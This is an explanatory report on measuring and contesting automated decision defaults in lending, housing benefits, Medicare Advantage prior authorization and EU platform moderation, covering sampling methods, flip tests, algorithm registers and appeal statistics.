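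The third person is necessary because the second officer also makes mistakes. If 1% of the original decisions are wrong and the second officer gets 5% of cases wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about three real errors, and the second officer will raise about 15 false alarms.

The sample size depends on how rare errors are. If e is the error rate and n is the number of cases, then:

chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

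With an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Suppose the lender checks 300 cases and finds no errors. The error rate could still be above zero, so the useful question is how high it could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ to 5% and solving for e gives approximately:

upper bound on the error rate = 3 ÷ n

If a check of 300 cases finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, with 95% confidence. At 10,000 applications a month, that allows for up to 100 wrong decisions a month. The bound is much looser for smaller groups. If only 30 of the 300 applicants were over 60, the lender knows only that its error rate for people over 60 is probably below 10%. The formula also holds only if the checkers recognise every error. If they notice only 60% of errors, the bound for the full sample rises from 1% to about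 1.7%.

A sample drawn only from reviewed cases can't reveal errors in automatic decisions, though many organisations may prefer it because those files already have notes. Suppose 100 of the lender's 2,000 reviewed decisions are wrong, along with 80 of its 8,000 automatic approvals. A sample of reviewed cases would miss all 80 wrong approvals, however large it was. Complaints are unlikely to reveal them either, because applicants rarely complain about being approved.

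The lender could instead check 300 cases from each group. If it found errors in 5% of the reviewed cases and 1% of the automatic ones, it would weight each rate by the size of its group:

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

The sample has 18 errors in 600 cases, or 3%. This overstates the lender's overall error rate because reviewed cases make up a much larger share of the sample than of its normal workload.

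Re-review raises an ethical concern, since more people read applicants' financial records. The lender must also be willing to reopen any wrongful decline it finds. The main source of bias is that the second officer may share the first one's blind spots. If neither knows that a certain type of payslip includes back wages, they will agree on the wrong answer.

### Planting errors

Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch takes a large random sample. At a 1% error rate, 300 cases contain about three errors, too few to tell whether reviewers catch most of them. Organisations can solve this by planting errors, which can also give reviewers practice.

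The lender takes closed files with agreed answers, changes some of the recommendations to wrong ones, and mixes all the files into the officers' queue. It uses the wrong recommendations to measure the catch rate and the correct ones to measure the false override rate. The software removes the test files before any letter goes out. If officers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 75%.

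Using closed files protects applicants, because an error that gets through can't cause anyone to be denied a loan. Officers should know that tests take place, but not when. Disciplining individuals over the results would be unfair, since 40 errors shared among ten officers is only four each. The main bias is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Copying the kinds of errors found in the random sample is one way to reduce it.

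### Switching the default

A flip test measures how much a default affects final decisions. The software randomly switches the default, and the lender compares the decisions made under each one. This is safe only where either option is defensible. If the software defaulted to "decline" at random for people who clearly qualify, some of them would be refused a loan.

Suppose the lender's policy lets officers handle a borderline application by offering a smaller loan immediately or by asking for another payslip. Before the test, a panel picks out 400 applications for which both are reasonable. The software then randomly chooses which option to preset for each application. Officers offer the smaller loan to 150 of 200 applicants when it is preset, and to 70 of 200 when the payslip request is preset. The flip rate is 75% − 35% = 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 31 to 49.

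Assigning presets at random still affects how soon an applicant gets money, so the lender should limit the delay, let officers change any preset, and stop the test if one option is clearly worse. A lender that refuses to randomise still imposes one of the presets on everybody without knowing what it does, though some people will object to experimenting on applicants at all. The emergency departments in California that varied the preset number of opioid tablets ran a similar test on a more sensitive decision.

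The main bias comes from using only defensible options. Officers probably have weaker opinions about borderline cases, so the 40-point figure likely overstates how much a preset influences decisions in clear ones.

### Comparing before and after a change

The lender can also learn from a change it has already made, if the inventory records the date. In March, it changed the preset for applicants with a risk between 15% and 20% from "approve" to "decline". Suppose officers approved 70% of this group in the three months before the change and 30% in the three months after, a drop of 40 percentage points. For applicants with a risk between 10% and 15%, the preset was "approve" throughout, and approvals fell from 90% to 85%. If approvals would have fallen equally in both groups without the change, the new preset accounts for about 35 points of the drop.

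The comparison group controls only for influences that affect both groups equally. If the lender also retrained its model in March, the applicants between 15% and 20% might differ from those in that range before. The study of the US immigration detention tool had the same problem.

This method doesn't require random assignment, but it exposes everyone to the new setting before anybody knows its effect. The lender should decide beforehand what result would lead it to restore the old setting. Even a clean comparison can show only that the preset changed officers' decisions. The lender still needs repayment data to judge whether declining those applicants was right.

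### Why a short test can mislead

Reviewers may behave differently in the first weeks of a test than they do a year later. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt as they keep using a tool.

They divide the effect into parts, which are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that after a year, officers who have never had the model's recommendations decide 80% of cases correctly. Officers who see recommendations for the first time that day get 88% right, and those who have had them all year get 83%. Officers who had them all year and have just lost them get 76%.

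| Effect | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | First use against no use | +8 points |
| Habituation | A year of use against first use | −5 points |
| Global | A year of use against no use | +3 points |
| Skilling | Help removed after a year against no use | −4 points |

A one-day trial would show the 8 points, but the lender would end up with 3. If the software went down, the lender's officers would also do worse than if they had never used it.

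Randomly showing or hiding the recommendation for each case doesn't fix this. An officer who sees it half the time gets only half the usual exposure. Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting bias for a simple model in which people agree with the algorithm more and more as they use it. In a long trial, the estimate differs from the true global effect by:

bias = −(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

Here p is the share of cases with a recommendation, a is the algorithm's accuracy, and b is how much more likely people are to agree with it after long, constant use than at first. If p is 50%, a is 90% and b is 20 points, the trial understates the benefit by 8 points. Growing deference helps in this example because the algorithm is usually right. If the algorithm were wrong more often than right, the trial would overstate the benefit.

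A flip test may have a similar problem. If the preset keeps switching at random, officers may learn that it is not a recommendation and start to ignore it, so a long test could understate the influence of a fixed preset.

Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no access, and having the rest gain or lose it on staggered dates. This design can estimate all four effects, but it needs many people. In their simulations of growing deference, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with more than about 175 decision-makers when b was 20 points, and more than about 833 when b was 10. The model must also stay the same throughout the trial.

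A lender with 20 officers could instead repeat the planted-error test every few months, which would show whether the catch rate was falling, but not why. It's also unclear how large habituation is in practice. In an earlier field experiment with a judge making bail decisions, there was no sign that seeing recommendations affected later cases, though the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

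### What public registers show

People outside an organisation can't run these tests, so they depend on what it publishes. In Britain, all government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The requirement also covers other national public bodies that deliver services or deal directly with the public.

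The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance (2023) has sections on how a tool fits into a decision, what staff see, how they review its output, how often it runs and how people can appeal. In its fictional example, a council uses a tool to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. Staff check the allocations, and a director approves them before any letters go out. A reader can infer that this is an approval rule, but the guidance has no separate field for the preset result, the effort of overriding it, or what happens if the director doesn't respond. The council counts overrides but doesn't give the number in its record. The government has since updated the template, so newer records may be more detailed.

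The *Algorithmic transparency records* search page lets users filter by organisation, function, technical capability, phase and region, but not by degree of automation. Anyone who wanted to list every tool that acts without human review would have to read the records one by one.

That is still feasible, because there were only about 80 records by 2025 (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*). Nobody formally reviews the records, and an organisation faces no penalty for leaving a tool out. Organisations must update a record after a substantive change, which can include a change to the process around the tool, but they decide for themselves what counts as substantive. A department that moved a threshold from 20% to 15% could easily consider that too minor to report. China's register has stricter reporting rules, which require companies to report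 changes within ten working days, but it gives the public less detail, only a short summary.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain each restriction on a user's content or account and submit the explanation to a public database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists two required fields on automation. One records whether the platform detected the content automatically, and the other records whether the decision was "fully automated", "partially automated" or "not automated".

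The documentation doesn't define "partially". A platform might delete a post unless a moderator objects within an hour, or it might wait for a moderator to approve the deletion. Both could count as partially automated, but only the first deletes the post if no moderator acts.

Over about six months in 2026, the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms, with 43% of decisions labelled fully automated. *DSA statements of reasons*, an independent analysis of the data, shows that Google Shopping submits the large majority of statements, nearly all about product listings, so the 43% figure is a poor guide to automation on social media in particular.

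Platforms also choose their own labels. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) cites research showing that X reported only manual moderation to the DSA Transparency Database while acknowledging automated tools in its own transparency reports. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of 353 million early records, found that the eight largest social media platforms only partly followed the database's structure.

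Brandes read one recent statement from each of 25 platforms. Eighteen contained no explanation of why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. But it illustrates Brandes's point that platforms can fill in a required field without giving the information it is meant to collect.

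Compared with the lender's inventory, both registers leave out most of what defines a default:

| Item | UK records | EU database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a person takes part | Described in free text | One of three labels |
| Which result comes preset | No separate field | No field |
| What happens if nobody acts | No separate field | No field |
| Steps to override | No separate field | No field |
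| When the setting last changed | No separate field | No field |

Either register could add these fields with fairly little effort. The British guidance warns that publishing too much detail can help people game a system, which is a good reason to keep some fraud thresholds secret. It is a weaker reason to hide what the system does when nobody acts, unless people could exploit a time-out that leads to approval.

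## How can the people affected challenge a default?

A public register may tell people that a system exists without giving them any way to change it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a study that describes Canada's federal AI register as offering visibility without contestability. Contestability is how far affected people can challenge a decision, or the rule behind it, and get it changed. A person can win their own case without changing the rule.

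### Three challenges to one refusal

Dana didn't get her housing allowance because the model counted €900 of back wages as regular income. She could object to three things:

- The facts. The letter puts her income at €2,600 a month, but her form and her April payslip both show €1,700.
- The judgment. The office might accept all her figures and still argue that the €900 counts as regular income, perhaps because her employer has paid her back wages before. Dana would then have to argue about how the rule applies to her.
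- The default. The software scores claims before the file is complete, fills the box with "refuse", and makes that final if no caseworker acts within five days.

The challenge to the facts is the easiest to win. Dana sends in her April payslip, Omar changes the decision, and the office pays her. But the software still works as before. If the model misreads 200 claims like hers each year, the other 199 people still get a refusal. Dana's win may even protect the default, since she now has little reason to keep arguing about a setting, and an office that gives in to everyone who appeals could keep a bad default for years.

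The two kinds of challenge also need different evidence. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the information needed to justify using a model on a whole population can be very different from what one person needs to understand and use a decision about them. Dana can win her case with a payslip, but to challenge the default she would need to know how many people with back wages the office refused, which isn't in her file.

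One wrongly denied claim can lead an insurer to find a faulty software setting, but it doesn't always. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, describes a case of each kind. In the first, an insurer's software should have sent certain claims to a person but didn't. It picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, treated the provider as out of network, and denied a $108 claim. The insurer discovered the fault only when the watchdog asked for the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other claims. In the second, a provider disputed an unpaid radiotherapy bill and sent a screenshot of the insurer's own approval. The insurer reversed the denial and corrected its software.

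A single appeal can lead to a default being fixed if somebody asks why the error happened. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of real challenges to AI systems, found that harm to individuals is often a starting point for broader challenges to a system's design or use.

### From notice to remedy

Even a good case can fail along the way, because each step of an appeal has defaults of its own.

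People need to be told about a default before they can challenge it. If the deadline for challenging a refusal runs from the day the office sends its letter, and silence counts as agreement, someone who never opens the letter is treated as having accepted the refusal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports a survey by Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal. Some didn't know how and others didn't expect a response, so an organisation would have been wrong to assume from their silence that all of them were satisfied.

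Next, the person needs reasons they can check. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) separates three ways a challenge can fail: the person gets no reason, gets a reason they can't verify, or has evidence but nowhere to take it. Dana's letter says she earns too much, but not which payslip the figure came from. If the office shares the file only with people who ask, most people will never see the mistake. Among the paper's observable cases, access to evidence was strongly associated with success, although people with evidence may also have had stronger cases or better help.

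Some explanations don't help people challenge a decision they think is wrong. Researchers use "recourse" to mean helping someone who accepts a decision as correct get a different one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) contrasts this with contestability, where the person thinks the decision is wrong. A letter telling Dana that she would qualify if she earned €601 less would be recourse, which wouldn't help her because she already qualifies.

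The person then has to supply new evidence, often by a short deadline. The 2022 inspection found insurers asking doctors for unnecessary documents and denying requests when the doctors didn't reply. One insurer asked for records of a patient's earlier Botox treatment that were already in the file. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of public services, found that contesting a decision was burdensome and that applicants might not succeed without support. It also describes rules that instead required officials to ask about a person's circumstances before a denial. For example, applicants in the United States could provide context before an office rejected them over a criminal record. In Dana's case, asking "Did your March pay include any one-off payments?" might have made an appeal unnecessary.

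A second caseworker who reviews the file and sees "refuse" beside a score of 0.8 is exposed to much the same influence as the first. The radiology experiments suggest hiding the recommendation and score until the reviewer has reached an answer, though reviewers who see them afterwards may still change their answer to match.

Another setting determines whether a case goes automatically to an outside reviewer. In private Medicare Advantage plans, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and individual plans on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic step. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, reports that appeals in 2025 overturned 67% of challenged denials in Medicare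 Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace plans. The federal watchdog has suggested that insurers may examine a first appeal more closely when they know an outsider will review any denial they uphold. That is plausible, but the three markets also differ in their patients and the care those patients request, which could affect the rates too.

The last step is the remedy, which can come too late if the refusal stands during the appeal. According to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, the median time from the first request to the appeal decision was six days for long-term care hospitals and five for rehabilitation hospitals. It was ten days or more in 16% of appeals for long-term care hospitals and 8% for rehabilitation hospitals. While they wait, patients may go without care or pay for it themselves. An insurer or benefits office could instead keep paying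 until the appeal is decided, but then someone who loses might have to repay money they have already spent.

### What the appeal figures show

Medicare Advantage insurers have to report their appeals, so their reports are an unusually good source on how often people challenge a refusal. The table covers prior authorization requests. The first column comes from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the second from KFF's newer analysis, and the third from HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*.

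| | All requests, 2024 | Standard requests, largest insurers, 2025 | Admission to skilled nursing facilities, 19 insurers, June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests denied, fully or partly | 7.7% | 12% | 12% |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | No figure | 18% |
| Appealed denials overturned, fully or partly | 80.7% | 67% | 95% |

The first two columns don't show a trend, because the 2025 data cover fewer insurers and leave out urgent requests. The middle column has a gap because insurers must publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number of appeals. As KFF points out, an insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

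It is tempting to read the 80.7% as the share of denials that were wrong. But nearly nine out of ten denials never reached an appeal. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of those that the appeal overturns, and u the unknown share of wrong denials among the rest. If every appeal reaches the right answer, then:

share of all denials that were wrong = a × r + (1 − a) × u

With the 2024 figures, this is 9.3% + 88.5% × u. Based on the appeal data alone, anywhere from about 9% to about 98% of all denials could have been wrong. The low figure assumes that every unappealed denial was correct, and the high figure assumes that every one was incorrect.

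As in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, which would make u lower than r. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor supplies a document left out the first time, not because the original decision was a mistake. But patients who are very ill or have nobody to help them may not appeal even when they would win.

To find the error rate, someone has to check a random sample, as the HHS Office of Inspector General did in its 2022 report. Its experts examined 247 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. An estimated 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% interval 8.9% to 19.3%). That is far below 80%, and some of these denials may have been allowable, because the guidance on insurers' own medical criteria was unclear.

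Of the denials in the sample where the request met the rules, only about a fifth had been reversed within three months. These reversals made up 2.8% of all denials. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a system can have a high success rate on appeal and still leave most of its mistakes uncorrected.

If 18% of skilled nursing denials are appealed and 95% of those are overturned, 17% of all these denials are reversed and 83% stand. As with the companies in the WISeR pilot, losing appeals therefore gives an insurer only a weak reason to change its initial decisions, although this doesn't show that any insurer denies care on that basis.

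The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. naviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth and developed nH Predict, the tool in the lawsuit over nursing care. These figures don't show what part the tool played. The watchdog also found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. There may be a good reason for the difference, but a patient couldn't discover it from their own letter.

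The watchdog challenged the default by recommending that the Medicare agency fix whatever is going wrong in the first reviews. The agency neither explicitly agreed nor disagreed. Massachusetts went further with private insurance. It made insurers submit detailed data by type of service, then banned prior authorization for a range of services, including some that insurers nearly always approved. The ban applies even to patients who never appealed. KFF's examples of the services include physical therapy and scans for cancer patients.

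### Building systems that people can challenge

Researchers have proposed making systems easier to challenge from the start, which Almada calls contestability by design in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019). Almada argues that a legal right to human intervention can fail in practice because it may be unclear which decisions it covers, people may lack the information to use it, and the person who intervenes may add biases of their own. Almada therefore wants contestability required at every stage of a system's life. At a minimum, users and third parties should be able to get a human to intervene. Including third parties matters for defaults because a tenants' association could see a pattern that Dana can't.

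Alfrink and colleagues (2023) define contestability as a continuing relationship between the people affected and those who control the system, in which human intervention is always possible. On this view, affected people should help decide how a model represents them before anyone uses it, and be able to question the whole system as well as its decisions. The system could let them change an input and see what happens to the output. It could also publish appeals, so that people can find others with the same problem, and let groups ask for an explanation together.

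*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability much more narrowly, as the ability to alter a past decision. That definition would be easier to test, but it would cover only two of Dana's three challenges.

*Shaping Our Tools*, by Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, focuses on the professionals who use a system. Its main example is predictive coding, software that helps lawyers pick out relevant documents in a lawsuit. The software derives its rules from data, its reasoning may be opaque, and its behaviour can change over time, so an explanation of how it works is of limited use to a lawyer. The paper calls for letting lawyers question and engage with the system as they work, instead of relying on courts to sort out problems afterwards, case by case and at great expense. In Dana's case, Omar would be able to mark the €900 as a one-off payment and see the score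 change before any letter went out.

All three are proposals, and no field trial seems to have compared a system like these with an ordinary appeals process. It is therefore unclear whether they would correct more mistakes or mainly help people who would have appealed anyway.

### Who has a say in the setting

The chance to challenge a decision may also come too late. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can leave people with the appearance of a choice while weakening their ability to make one. A system ranks the options or turns need and merit into scores, and the person then accepts, complies or fails to appeal. The person may have drifted into what looks from outside like a decision, without a chance to question the terms.

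Ji argues that recourse usually begins after someone else has set the goal, such as getting a particular score, and that research on human oversight is mostly about the doctor or caseworker who uses the system, not the person it affects. Ji wants organisations to keep records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, let people revisit decisions, and offer second chances when a recommended path fails.

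This is a philosophical argument without an empirical test, and it fits choices about education or careers better than Dana's housing claim, because she knows exactly what she wants. But the argument gives a reason not to treat silence as consent. Patients left about 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials unchallenged in 2024, and nobody can tell from that number how many of them agreed with the decision.

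People can be given a say earlier, but often without the power to change a setting. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya*, most efforts to involve the public in AI only inform or consult people. It adds that New York City's rules on bias audits led to procedural compliance but left any problems for other mechanisms to fix.

Workers also have little influence over the tools they use, and may want something different from what developers build. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about 171 work tasks. Workers preferred AI that was straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers reported designing for politeness, strictness and imagination. For example, a strict system might reject a form submitted without a payslip, while a tolerant one would hold the form until the payslip arrived. However, the survey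 recruited participants online and asked about general traits, not specific defaults such as thresholds or time limits. Evidence on what happens when workers help choose the defaults is hard to find.

There is still a practical reason to involve them. After seeing a few files like Dana's, Omar would know that the model misreads back wages, probably long before a manager noticed it in the statistics. The city could let caseworkers demand a review of a setting when they keep correcting the same mistake. That would work only if they had time to notice mistakes and didn't fear being blamed for slowing the queue.

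### Cost, gaming and delay

The usual argument for limiting appeals is that they take up staff time. Suppose an appeal takes the city two hours, and 11.5% of the 200 people with misread payslips appeal, the same share as in Medicare Advantage. Those 23 appeals would take 46 hours, while finding the cause and correcting all 200 files might take 90. Handling only the appeals would take less time because the other 177 people would go without their money. If all 200 people appealed, it would take 400 hours. Fixing the setting would also prevent next year's 200 mistakes.

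A group challenge can help people who would never appeal alone. The Robodebt class action ended with the government cancelling every debt that relied on averaging, whether or not the person had contested it. But that took years, and a settlement can leave people out. Michigan's excluded most of the people accused of fraud through its MiDAS system.

A quicker option would be to require the city to review the setting after three successful appeals with the same cause. At 23 such appeals a year, a review would start in about seven weeks. The city might avoid this by recording a different cause each time, so someone outside the department should classify the causes. Errors that nobody appeals would not trigger a review, but regulators can look for them by checking a random sample of refusals, as HHS Office of Inspector General's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* recommends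 for Medicaid.

Some people will abuse an appeals process, for example by appealing a fair decision just to keep payments going. Organisations can discourage this by making appeals harder. A 2024 paper describes AppealMod, a system that deliberately adds friction to reduce online moderators' workload. But extra steps can also put off people with a good case and little time. Publishing the details of successful appeals could also help fraudsters, but an independent body could examine sensitive cases and thresholds in confidence.

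The old default keeps producing refusals while the setting is under review. In the meantime, the city could suspend automatic refusals for the affected group and send those claims to a caseworker. Switching the default to "pay" for everyone would be quicker, but it would also pay people like Dana's neighbour, who don't qualify.
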